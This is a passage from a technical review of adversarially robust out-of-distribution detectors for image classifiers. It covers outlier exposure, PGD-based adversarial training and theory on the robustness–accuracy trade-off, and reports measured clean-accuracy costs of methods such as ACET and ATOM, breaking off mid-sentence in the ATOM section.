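# Clean accuracy and clean detection costs of adversarially robust out-of-distribution detectors

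## What these detectors are and how their costs are counted

An out-of-distribution detector is a test that runs alongside an image classifier. The classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, and the detector flags images that belong to none of them. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A network trained on it will assign a picture of an apple to one of those ten classes, and the detector should flag the picture. Images from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and images outside all the classes are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers.

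Such detectors often fail under adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes too small for a person to notice that an attacker computes to change the network's output. An attacker can alter an outlier so that it passes as in-distribution, or alter an in-distribution image so that the detector flags it (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Data*). *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, where the first attack makes dense fog pass for a normal road and the second makes a normal road trigger needless braking. Researchers can train a detector to resist these attacks, but the training usually makes it perform worse on unaltered images, and this loss is called the clean cost.

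### Confidence as a detection score

The simplest detector needs no extra parts. A classifier with K classes computes one number per class, the logit f_k(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using it as the detection score. The detector accepts an image if the confidence is above a threshold and flags it otherwise.

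A classifier's confidence can be misleading at face value and still be useful for detection, which depends only on how inputs rank against each other. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Yet a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

The exponential in the softmax causes part of the inflation by turning a small gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. With two classes, a logit gap of 3 gives a confidence of 95%.

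A deeper reason is what the classifier learns. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane that shares the features separating the two animals. Ordinary training does not penalise this. They tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and set each threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images. At those thresholds, logit-based detectors accepted more than 60% of outliers on average. Conversely, ImageNet photographs that show several objects get low confidence, even though they are in-distribution, because more than one label fits.

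*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, some of which extend to infinity, and is linear (plus a constant) inside each. Along almost any ray that runs out into an infinite region, the logits grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the others widens without limit and confidence approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, but it does show that networks have to be trained to have low confidence far from the training data.

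### Training on outliers, then on attacked outliers

The usual way to put it there is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced. The classifier trains on its normal labelled images and, at the same time, on an auxiliary set of outliers for which the correct output is "no idea", meaning equal probability for every class:

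$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{aux}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(z), U)\big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, CE is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the target, U is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and λ sets the weight of the second task. The auxiliary outliers and the test outliers must come from separate data, otherwise the detector could score well by memorising the test outliers. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used images scraped from the web as auxiliary outliers and set λ to 0.5. The share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 89.3% to 97.8%.

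None of this protects against an attacker. A network can be unconfident at every outlier in the training set and highly confident a tiny step away from each. Hein and colleagues therefore trained on the worst point in the neighbourhood of each outlier:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(f(z+\delta), U)$$

The inner maximisation finds the altered outlier on which the network's output is furthest from uniform, given that the perturbation δ may change each pixel by at most the budget ε. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that outlier. Their loss used the logarithm of the confidence, which also pushes the output towards uniform, but later work mostly writes the cross-entropy form.

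Hein and colleagues used blurred noise and scrambled photographs as outliers to avoid overlap with in-distribution images. Such overlap bears directly on the clean cost because the worst point near an outlier might be an in-distribution image, and the two halves of the loss would then push the model toward opposite outputs for it. This almost never happens with noise, but it is harder to rule out with auxiliary photographs that resemble the training classes.

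Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so the standard approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the basis of adversarial training for classifiers.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
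3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues, for example, train with a budget of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, and ten steps of 2/255. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

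PGD may not reach the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient methods will not do much better. Detectors are harder to test with PGD than classifiers, because their training flattens the confidence around outliers until the gradient can be exactly zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore start from several kinds of altered image and add an attack that uses no gradients. Any robustness figure based only on attacks is optimistic, since a better attack can only lower it, whereas a guaranteed AUROC rests on a proof that holds for any attack.

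The same maximisation can be applied to the in-distribution images. Writing the objective with two switches, a and b, each either 0 or 1, covers the main training schemes at once:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le a\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta), y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{aux}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(f(z+\delta), U)\Big]$$

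With a switch at 0 the budget on that side is zero and the images stay as they are.

| Attack ID images (a) | Attack outliers (b) | Outlier weight (λ) | What the training produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Plain classifier |
| 0 | 0 | above 0 | Outlier exposure model |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Robust classifier, trained without outliers |
| 0 | 1 | above 0 | Detector trained against outlier-only attacks |
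| 1 | 1 | above 0 | Detector trained against two-sided attacks |

The terms inside the brackets vary between methods. HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, penalises the difference between the network's output before and after the attack, and keeps a separate term for accuracy on clean images. It still has the switch settings of the last row.

Training against attacks on the classes does not replace training against attacks on the outliers, or the reverse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained four small networks on a toy problem in the plane, with two square regions for the classes and two for the outliers. The network trained with attacks on only the class regions classified every reachable point correctly but still let perturbed outliers through. Attacking only the outliers in training produced the opposite weakness. The network trained with both attacks made no errors of either kind. However,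 the squares were far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist, so the toy problem cannot show how much robustness reduces clean accuracy or detection when classes and outliers lie close together.

Some researchers deliberately don't train their detectors to be robust to perturbations of in-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues argue that an imperceptible change should never turn an outlier into a member of a class, whereas an in-distribution image with a strange enough perturbation might reasonably count as an outlier. They add that robustness on in-distribution images lowers accuracy, which discourages people from using such methods.

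### AUROC, FPR95 and a worked example

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the detector scores a random in-distribution image as more familiar than a random outlier. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The robust AUROC under an outlier-only attack is computed after perturbing each outlier to raise its familiarity score as much as possible.

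Suppose there are three in-distribution images and three outliers, which makes nine pairs. The numbers below are invented.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| ID confidences | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Outlier confidences | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Attack adds to each outlier | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Outlier confidences under attack | 0.95, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.67, 0.47, 0.32 |
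| Pairs in the right order under attack | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The standard model gets one of the nine pairs wrong, scoring the ID image at 0.6 and the outlier at 0.7. Its clean AUROC is 89%, and the attack lowers it to 56%, barely better than guessing. The robust model gets two pairs wrong even before the attack, because the outlier at 0.65 scores higher than two of the three ID images. The attack changes its scores too little to make any more pairs wrong, so its AUROC stays at 78%. The robust model's clean detection cost is therefore one pair in nine, or 11 percentage points. Under attack, it ranks two more pairs correctly than the standard model does.

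AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. With only three in-distribution images, the threshold has to accept all of them. That puts it at 0.6 for the standard model and 0.5 for the robust one. Each model then accepts one of the three outliers, so robustness does not worsen FPR95 here.

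FPR95 has two meanings. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark, treats in-distribution images as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, as does *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the later version of that benchmark. Under this second definition, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that are flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. In the example, catching all three outliers means flagging one of the three in-distribution images with the standard model and two with the robust one, so the same six scores per model now show a large clean cost. AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the positive and negative classes leaves it unchanged.

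### Three costs and three reference models

Most images a classifier receives in ordinary use have not been attacked. Any loss of accuracy or detection performance on clean images therefore affects nearly every input, while robustness helps only on the rare attacked one.

The most obvious loss is in accuracy, meaning the classifier labels fewer clean in-distribution images correctly. Detection can also get worse while accuracy holds, and the drop in clean AUROC measures that. An average AUROC can hide a third loss, which is worse detection of the outliers that most resemble the training data.

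Yang and colleagues call outliers near when they differ from the in-distribution images only in meaning, and far when they also differ plainly in style or domain. The standard near set for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. It has a class for pickup trucks, for example, where CIFAR-10 has trucks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use two near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and four far ones: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. A simple average over the six gives far outliers twice the weight of near ones. Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave no clear line between similar and dissimilar, Zhang and colleagues sort its test sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors, so "near" there partly just means "difficult".

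Each cost is the difference in performance between a robust detector and a reference model, so its size depends on the reference. Comparing the detector with a plain classifier measures the total cost. Comparing it with an outlier exposure model isolates the effect of robustness, since both models have trained on outliers. Comparing it with a robust classifier measures what adding detection changes, which suits someone who has already accepted adversarial training.

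The choice of baseline can determine whether a detector appears to gain or lose clean performance. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, HALO's clean AUROC averages 91.1% over the six outlier sets. This is more than five points below the outlier exposure model's 96.6%, with the two largest losses on the two near sets, but 19 points above the 72.0% of TRADES, a standard robust classifier that trains without outliers. The same is true of accuracy. HALO classifies 84.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.6% for TRADES, but a plain network of the same type reached 95.0% in the experiments of Meinke and colleagues. The two groups trained differently, so the gap of about eleven points is only a rough figure, but its direction is not in doubt.

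The reversal also occurs when only the outliers are attacked in training. Meinke and colleagues measured ATOM, which trains this way, with house numbers as the outliers. Its clean AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 93.8% for the plain classifier and 97.3% for the outlier exposure model. The result can correctly be reported as a small gain or a loss of about three points, depending on the baseline.

The plain classifier has the best claim to be the reference for accuracy, because Yang and colleagues' definition of the task requires that detection not harm classification. Outlier exposure is a less consistent reference because its effect on accuracy varies. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy would barely change, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Meinke and colleagues outlier exposure lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Li and colleagues, using a different set of auxiliary outliers,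 found that it significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% on images of the same classes with an altered appearance. Where outlier exposure has already lowered accuracy, a loss measured against it understates the loss relative to the plain classifier.

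## What theory says about an unavoidable conflict

No training method can fully prevent the loss of clean performance if the conflict between robustness and clean performance comes from the images, but a better method might if the loss comes from how networks learn. Theorists have mostly studied this question for classifiers, but many of their results also apply to detectors, because a detector is a classifier with two labels, in-distribution and outlier.

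### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

The best-known argument for an unavoidable conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed an artificial distribution in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

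The first feature is robust because a small change cannot turn 1 into −1, but it indicates the wrong label with probability 1 − p. Each of the other features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η or −η, depending on the label. One of these weak features alone barely predicts the label, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time when η is at least 3/√d.

With 10,000 weak features, an η of 0.03 is enough. An attacker who moves all the weak features by 2η, or 0.06, gives them exactly the other label's distribution. The averaging classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

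Tsipras and colleagues proved that this affects every accurate classifier. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under an attack with a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right on 95% of both. More data or a larger network cannot help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

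The argument applies to images only if part of a network's accuracy comes from features that a small attack can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues looked for such features in linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to the weakest ones. When they used standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was robust, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results match the theoretical model well, but they cover only linear classifiers and two digits.

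Another experiment tested whether clean accuracy falls simply because adversarial training leaves out clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. Training on half clean and half attacked images raised it to 84.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

One objection is that people recognise perturbed images easily, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network that stopped using those features would lose some accuracy.

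### The same model as a detector

The model applies to detection if y = 1 stands for an in-distribution image and y = −1 for an outlier. The calculation below uses values chosen for illustration, p = 0.9 and η√d = 3, not experimental results. The average of the weak features, scaled to a variance of 1, has a mean of 3 for in-distribution images and −3 for outliers. The attack again moves each weak feature by 2η.

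The table compares three detection scores. The combined score ranks an input lowest if its weak features average below zero, and otherwise ranks it by the robust feature.

| Detection score | Clean AUROC | AUROC, only outliers attacked | AUROC, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 100.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust feature alone | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Combined | 99.9 | 89.9 | 0.2 |

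The robust feature ranks 81% of pairs correctly and ties on another 18%, which count half, so its AUROC is 90%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, define robust detection with attacks on the outliers only: the detector has to accept clean in-distribution images and flag the worst perturbation of each outlier. In the illustration, the attack gives an outlier's weak features the same distribution as those of an in-distribution image, so only the robust feature can still tell the two apart. Suppose the detector flags a share r₋ of such inputs when the robust feature is −1 and a share r₊ when it is 1. Then

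$$\text{ID flagged} = 0.1\,r_- + 0.9\,r_+ \qquad\quad \text{attacked outliers caught} = 0.9\,r_- + 0.1\,r_+$$

The share of attacked outliers a detector catches is at most p/(1 − p) times the share of clean in-distribution images it flags, which is nine times for p = 0.9. A detector that accepts 95% of clean in-distribution images flags 5% of them, so it catches at most 45% of attacked outliers. To catch 90%, it has to flag at least 10% of clean in-distribution images. On clean inputs, the weak features separate in-distribution images from outliers with an error of about 0.1% on each side.

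This limits how robust a detector can be, but it does not necessarily lower clean AUROC. The combined score nearly reaches the 90% ceiling under attacks on outliers and still ranks 99.9% of clean pairs correctly. It can do so because the in-distribution images are unaltered, so a negative average of the weak features is strong evidence of an outlier.

Once the attacker can also alter in-distribution images, that evidence becomes misleading. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues then applies directly if outliers and in-distribution images are equally common, as they are in the definition of detection error in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020). With p = 0.9, a detector that is right on 99% of clean inputs is right on at most 9% when the attacker perturbs both outliers and in-distribution images. In this model, the conflict with clean AUROC comes from the attacker's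 ability to perturb both.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary without exceeding the budget.

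Their example shows how lowering either natural error or boundary error can raise the other. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into bands of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the bands makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a band with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, but it gets half of the inputs wrong with or without an attack.

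Both errors in the equation can be zero, so it does not imply a conflict. The conflict in the example arises because the bands are so narrow that an attacker can always reach the next one.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply the same split to detection. They replace the classifier's output with the entropy of the class probabilities minus the detection threshold. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. The boundary error is then the share of correctly handled inputs that an attack can move across the threshold. Moving the threshold away from the outliers makes it harder for an attack to move them across, but can also make the detector flag clean in-distribution images.

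The derivation motivates HALO's loss but does not guarantee its result. The derivation requires the entropy to stay stable under attack, whereas HALO keeps all the class probabilities stable, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe as a heuristic that works well in practice.

### The separation argument

The bands suggest testing whether different classes of real images lie far enough apart that an attack cannot make them overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever every two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is the attack budget.

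The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\; \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})$$

A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After an attack of size r, it is still at most r from its own class and at least r from any other. Its own class therefore remains the nearest, except for a possible tie when both distances equal r.

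They then measured the distances in four image collections. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the budget is measured the same way.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Gap needed | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
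| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The gaps between classes are wide enough in every dataset, although the house-number dataset passes only after three of its 73,257 examples are removed. Those three involved a duplicate image with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. The artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues fails the test because normal distributions extend indefinitely, so the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

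Their training runs on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the conflict comes from learning. An adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for the plain network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was right on about 93% of training images and 44% of test images. It was both accurate and fairly robust on the training images, but its accuracy and robustness dropped on new ones.

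Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, closed some of the gap in clean accuracy between robust and plain networks. On images of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for a plain network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network was still about seven points behind.

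The separation argument is limited because wide gaps between images are easy to find. Two different photographs nearly always differ strongly in at least one pixel, whether or not they show the same kind of object. Applying the distance rule also requires knowing every image that a class can contain. The theorem therefore rules out one reason robustness might be impossible, but it does not show that a network can learn the right function from the available images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues themselves note that they measured distances between samples, while the theorem is about whole distributions.

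### Near outliers and mislabelled auxiliary images

For detection, the relevant distance is between in-distribution images and outliers. The same reasoning gives a gap of twice the budget for two-sided attacks, which perturb both. If the attacker perturbs only outliers, a gap just larger than the budget is enough, because the in-distribution images do not move.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured distances between classes within a dataset, not between a dataset and its outliers. Pixel distance alone is unlikely to be the problem for near outliers, since a CIFAR-10 photograph and a CIFAR-100 photograph will usually differ strongly somewhere too. Overlapping content is a more serious difficulty. For example, a picture from CIFAR-100's road class counts as an outlier, but if it also shows a car, a very similar picture could appear among the CIFAR-10 automobiles. If the same picture could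 come from either source, the distance between the two distributions is zero, and no budget is small enough for the theorem to apply. A plain detector also makes unavoidable errors on such pictures, so robustness does not account for all of the poor performance on near outliers.

Mislabelled auxiliary images create the same conflict in training, because the network is trained to be both confident and unconfident about nearly identical images. But a few such images cannot explain a large unavoidable loss. If removing 1% of the images leaves the rest far enough apart, the distance rule is right on the other 99% even under attack, so the unavoidable loss is at most the share of images removed. A loss of several percentage points would need an overlap of similar size. That much overlap is implausible between CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but harder to rule out between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even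 though they share no classes.

### Two toy problems in the plane

The toy problem of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, in which only two-sided training produced a network without errors, meets the separation condition. The two class regions are 3 apart, and the nearest outlier region is 4 from a class, measured by the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Both distances are at least twice the budget of 1.5, so a perfect robust solution must exist.

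In the toy problem, plain outlier exposure already gave perfect clean accuracy and detection, and two-sided training added robustness without reducing either. The squares are twice the budget apart, while the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are nearly seven times the budget apart. Yet robust training lowers accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10 and not at all in the toy problem, so the loss is unlikely to come from classes being too close together. A more likely reason is that 1,000 random points cover a square in the plane very well, whereas no realistic training set covers the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images.

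Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used a different toy problem to explain ATD, their method that trains a separate network to tell in-distribution images from outliers. The toy problem has in-distribution points on a plane, outliers on one side of them, and artificial outliers that the researchers placed at random and replaced in every round of training. They trained the detector against an attacker with a budget of 1 and varied which points the attacker could move.

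Attacking the in-distribution points pushed the detector's boundary outwards, leaving a margin around them that was narrower on the side where the real outliers were. Attacking those outliers instead pulled the boundary in towards the in-distribution points, which slightly improved robustness for outliers but could reduce it for in-distribution points. Attacking both widened the margin mainly in directions with no real outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that robustness for in-distribution points may conflict with robustness for outliers.

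The two toy problems are compatible. Each side needs a margin as wide as the budget, so both margins fit if the gap is at least twice the budget. In a narrower gap, any margin that one side gains reduces the other's. However, the ATD example shows competition between two kinds of robustness and does not measure clean performance.

### Too little data or too simple a model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training examples robustness requires. Their two classes are spherical normal distributions in d dimensions with opposite centres. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy. A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to reach the same accuracy under attack. With fewer than roughly ε²√d/log d examples, every possible learning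 algorithm has an expected error under attack close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The size of this penalty depends on the data. In a second model, where every feature is either −1 or 1, a classifier can undo a small attack by rounding each feature, and a few examples are again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

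Both results show that a classifier trained on too few examples fails under attack, but neither shows that making it robust lowers its clean accuracy. People sometimes conflate the two claims. For example, *RODEO* (2025), which introduces a robust detector trained on generated outliers, cites Schmidt and colleagues among its sources for a trade-off between clean and robust performance when it discusses the detector's weaker clean results.

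Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, supply the missing link. They show that training on extra examples can make clean predictions worse even if every extra example has the correct label and a perfect solution exists. A small case with three inputs shows how this happens:

1. Suppose the correct answer always equals the first input. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with answer 0.
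2. Many linear rules fit this example. The learner picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 0), and always predicts 0.
3. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0).
4. The learner has moved closer to the right weight on the first input, but it has also put a wrong weight on the second.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the new rule is worse whenever the second input has more than three times the variance of the first. With variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. In adversarial training, the perturbed images correspond to the extra example.

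This kind of accuracy loss disappears once the training examples cover every direction. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that a method using extra unlabelled inputs removes it entirely in noiseless linear regression, and on CIFAR-10 they found that the loss shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found instead, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images and reduced it with many. The linear theory therefore establishes a possible cause of the loss in image networks, but not how much of the loss it explains.

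Another possibility is that the accurate and robust function is too complicated for the network. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which the label is the result of a very hard computation on the input, and one extra feature contains the answer with a size of only ε. A simple classifier that reads off the extra feature is always right on clean inputs. A perfect robust classifier also exists, but because an attack can erase the extra feature, it has to carry out the hard computation, which takes exponentially long and is infeasible in practice.

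Among simple classifiers, this looks the same as an unavoidable conflict. Nakkiran also gives a milder example in which linear classifiers have to trade accuracy for robustness, while a classifier that first rounds its inputs does not. These examples prove that a lack of complexity can cause the conflict, though he notes that the hard computation in the first example is unlikely to occur in nature. Whether image networks are too simple in this sense has to be tested by observing what happens as they grow.

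### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning with two labels needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is the strongest recent result on sample size, and although it appears to contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result, both can be true. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution, including the hardest ones, while Schmidt and colleagues chose a particular distribution on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy.

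Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe earlier work showing that minimising the error on attacked training data can fail even when the family of classifiers contains a perfect robust one. Their own procedure does this minimisation on many random subsets, each containing about half of the training data, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. This supports the view that some of the loss comes from the training procedure. However, running their procedure exactly would require a separate classifier for every possible subset, which makes it impractical for image networks.

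The theorem does not rule out a loss of clean performance. It guarantees a classifier whose error under attack is close to the lowest possible in the chosen family, but in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier with the lowest such error uses only the robust feature and has lower clean accuracy as a result. The theorem also requires training and test data from the same distribution, whereas a detector will encounter outliers unlike those it trained on.

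*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) addresses that last problem. They study when detection is learnable and show that several earlier negative results turn positive under a less demanding definition of learning. They consider different data at deployment, not adversarial perturbations. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves an impossibility result for detectors that set their threshold from unlabelled data. No such procedure can tell whether that data contains outliers or unusual in-distribution inputs if both have the same scores. This result doesn't involve an attacker changing pixels either.

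*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) comes closer to robust detection itself. It derives a lower limit on the confidence of attacked in-distribution images from the adversarial training loss. If the average loss under attack is at most L, the average probability of the correct class is at least

$$e^{-L}$$

For example, a loss of 0.5 guarantees an average confidence of at least 61%. Training on the classes alone sets no corresponding upper limit on the confidence for outliers, because the training data contains none. The result therefore covers only in-distribution images under attack and doesn't show how well the detector separates clean images from clean outliers.

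## Measured costs when only the outliers are attacked in training

In published experiments, attacking only the outliers during training reduced clean accuracy by between zero and nine percentage points, even though the classifier's own training images stayed clean and correctly labelled. The calculation in the previous section had suggested that a detector can resist such attacks and keep nearly all of its clean AUROC. Some of the detectors that lost almost no accuracy also gained almost no robustness from the training.

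### ACET, first on noise and then on photographs

Hein and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). ACET uses PGD to find the point near each outlier where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there. Each batch holds equal numbers of outliers and labelled images, and the labelled images stay unaltered.

The original ACET experiments used noise as outliers, 40 PGD steps and a very large budget of 0.3. ACET barely changed accuracy, which rose from 91.1% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10, fell from 68.0% to 67.8% on CIFAR-100, and changed by less than 0.2 points on house numbers and handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 model's clean AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers and changed little on three sets of photographs, where the largest loss was 1.4 points. Its AUROC on attacked noise rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, compared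 with 3.2% after training on the same noise without attacks.

These results show that detectors can gain robustness around noise with almost no loss in clean accuracy or clean detection. They provide little evidence about photographs that have something in common with the training classes, because Hein and colleagues attacked no natural outliers in training or testing.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained ACET on natural outliers instead. For CIFAR-10 they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from the web. They also limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, to 1, rather than the change to each pixel. This is a stronger attack than a pixel budget of 0.01, since a change of 0.01 to each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values has a length of only

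$$0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$$

The resulting CIFAR-10 model averaged 81.9% AUROC on attacked outliers, compared with 1.6% for a plain classifier and 8.7% for outlier exposure. Its accuracy was 94.1%, about two points below the plain classifier's 96.2%. Its clean AUROC was 94.7%, slightly above the plain classifier's 94.2% but 1.8 points below outlier exposure's.

Some of the two-point gap in accuracy probably comes from using different networks. The ACET model was a ResNet-18, while the other two were ResNet-50s, which are deeper. Augustin and colleagues could not train a robust ACET model with the ResNet-50 because the attack seemed to stop working partway through training. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100 even with the ResNet-18, and they left ACET out of that comparison.

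On house numbers, where every model was a ResNet-18, ACET reached an attacked AUROC of 96.0% and a classification accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 97.3% accuracy for the plain classifier. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal photographs into nine classes, ACET was 0.4 points less accurate than the plain classifier and one point less accurate than outlier exposure.

### ATOM and its reported results

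Chen and colleagues changed both the output of the network and the choice of outliers. ATOM adds one more class, number K + 1, for outliers, and trains with

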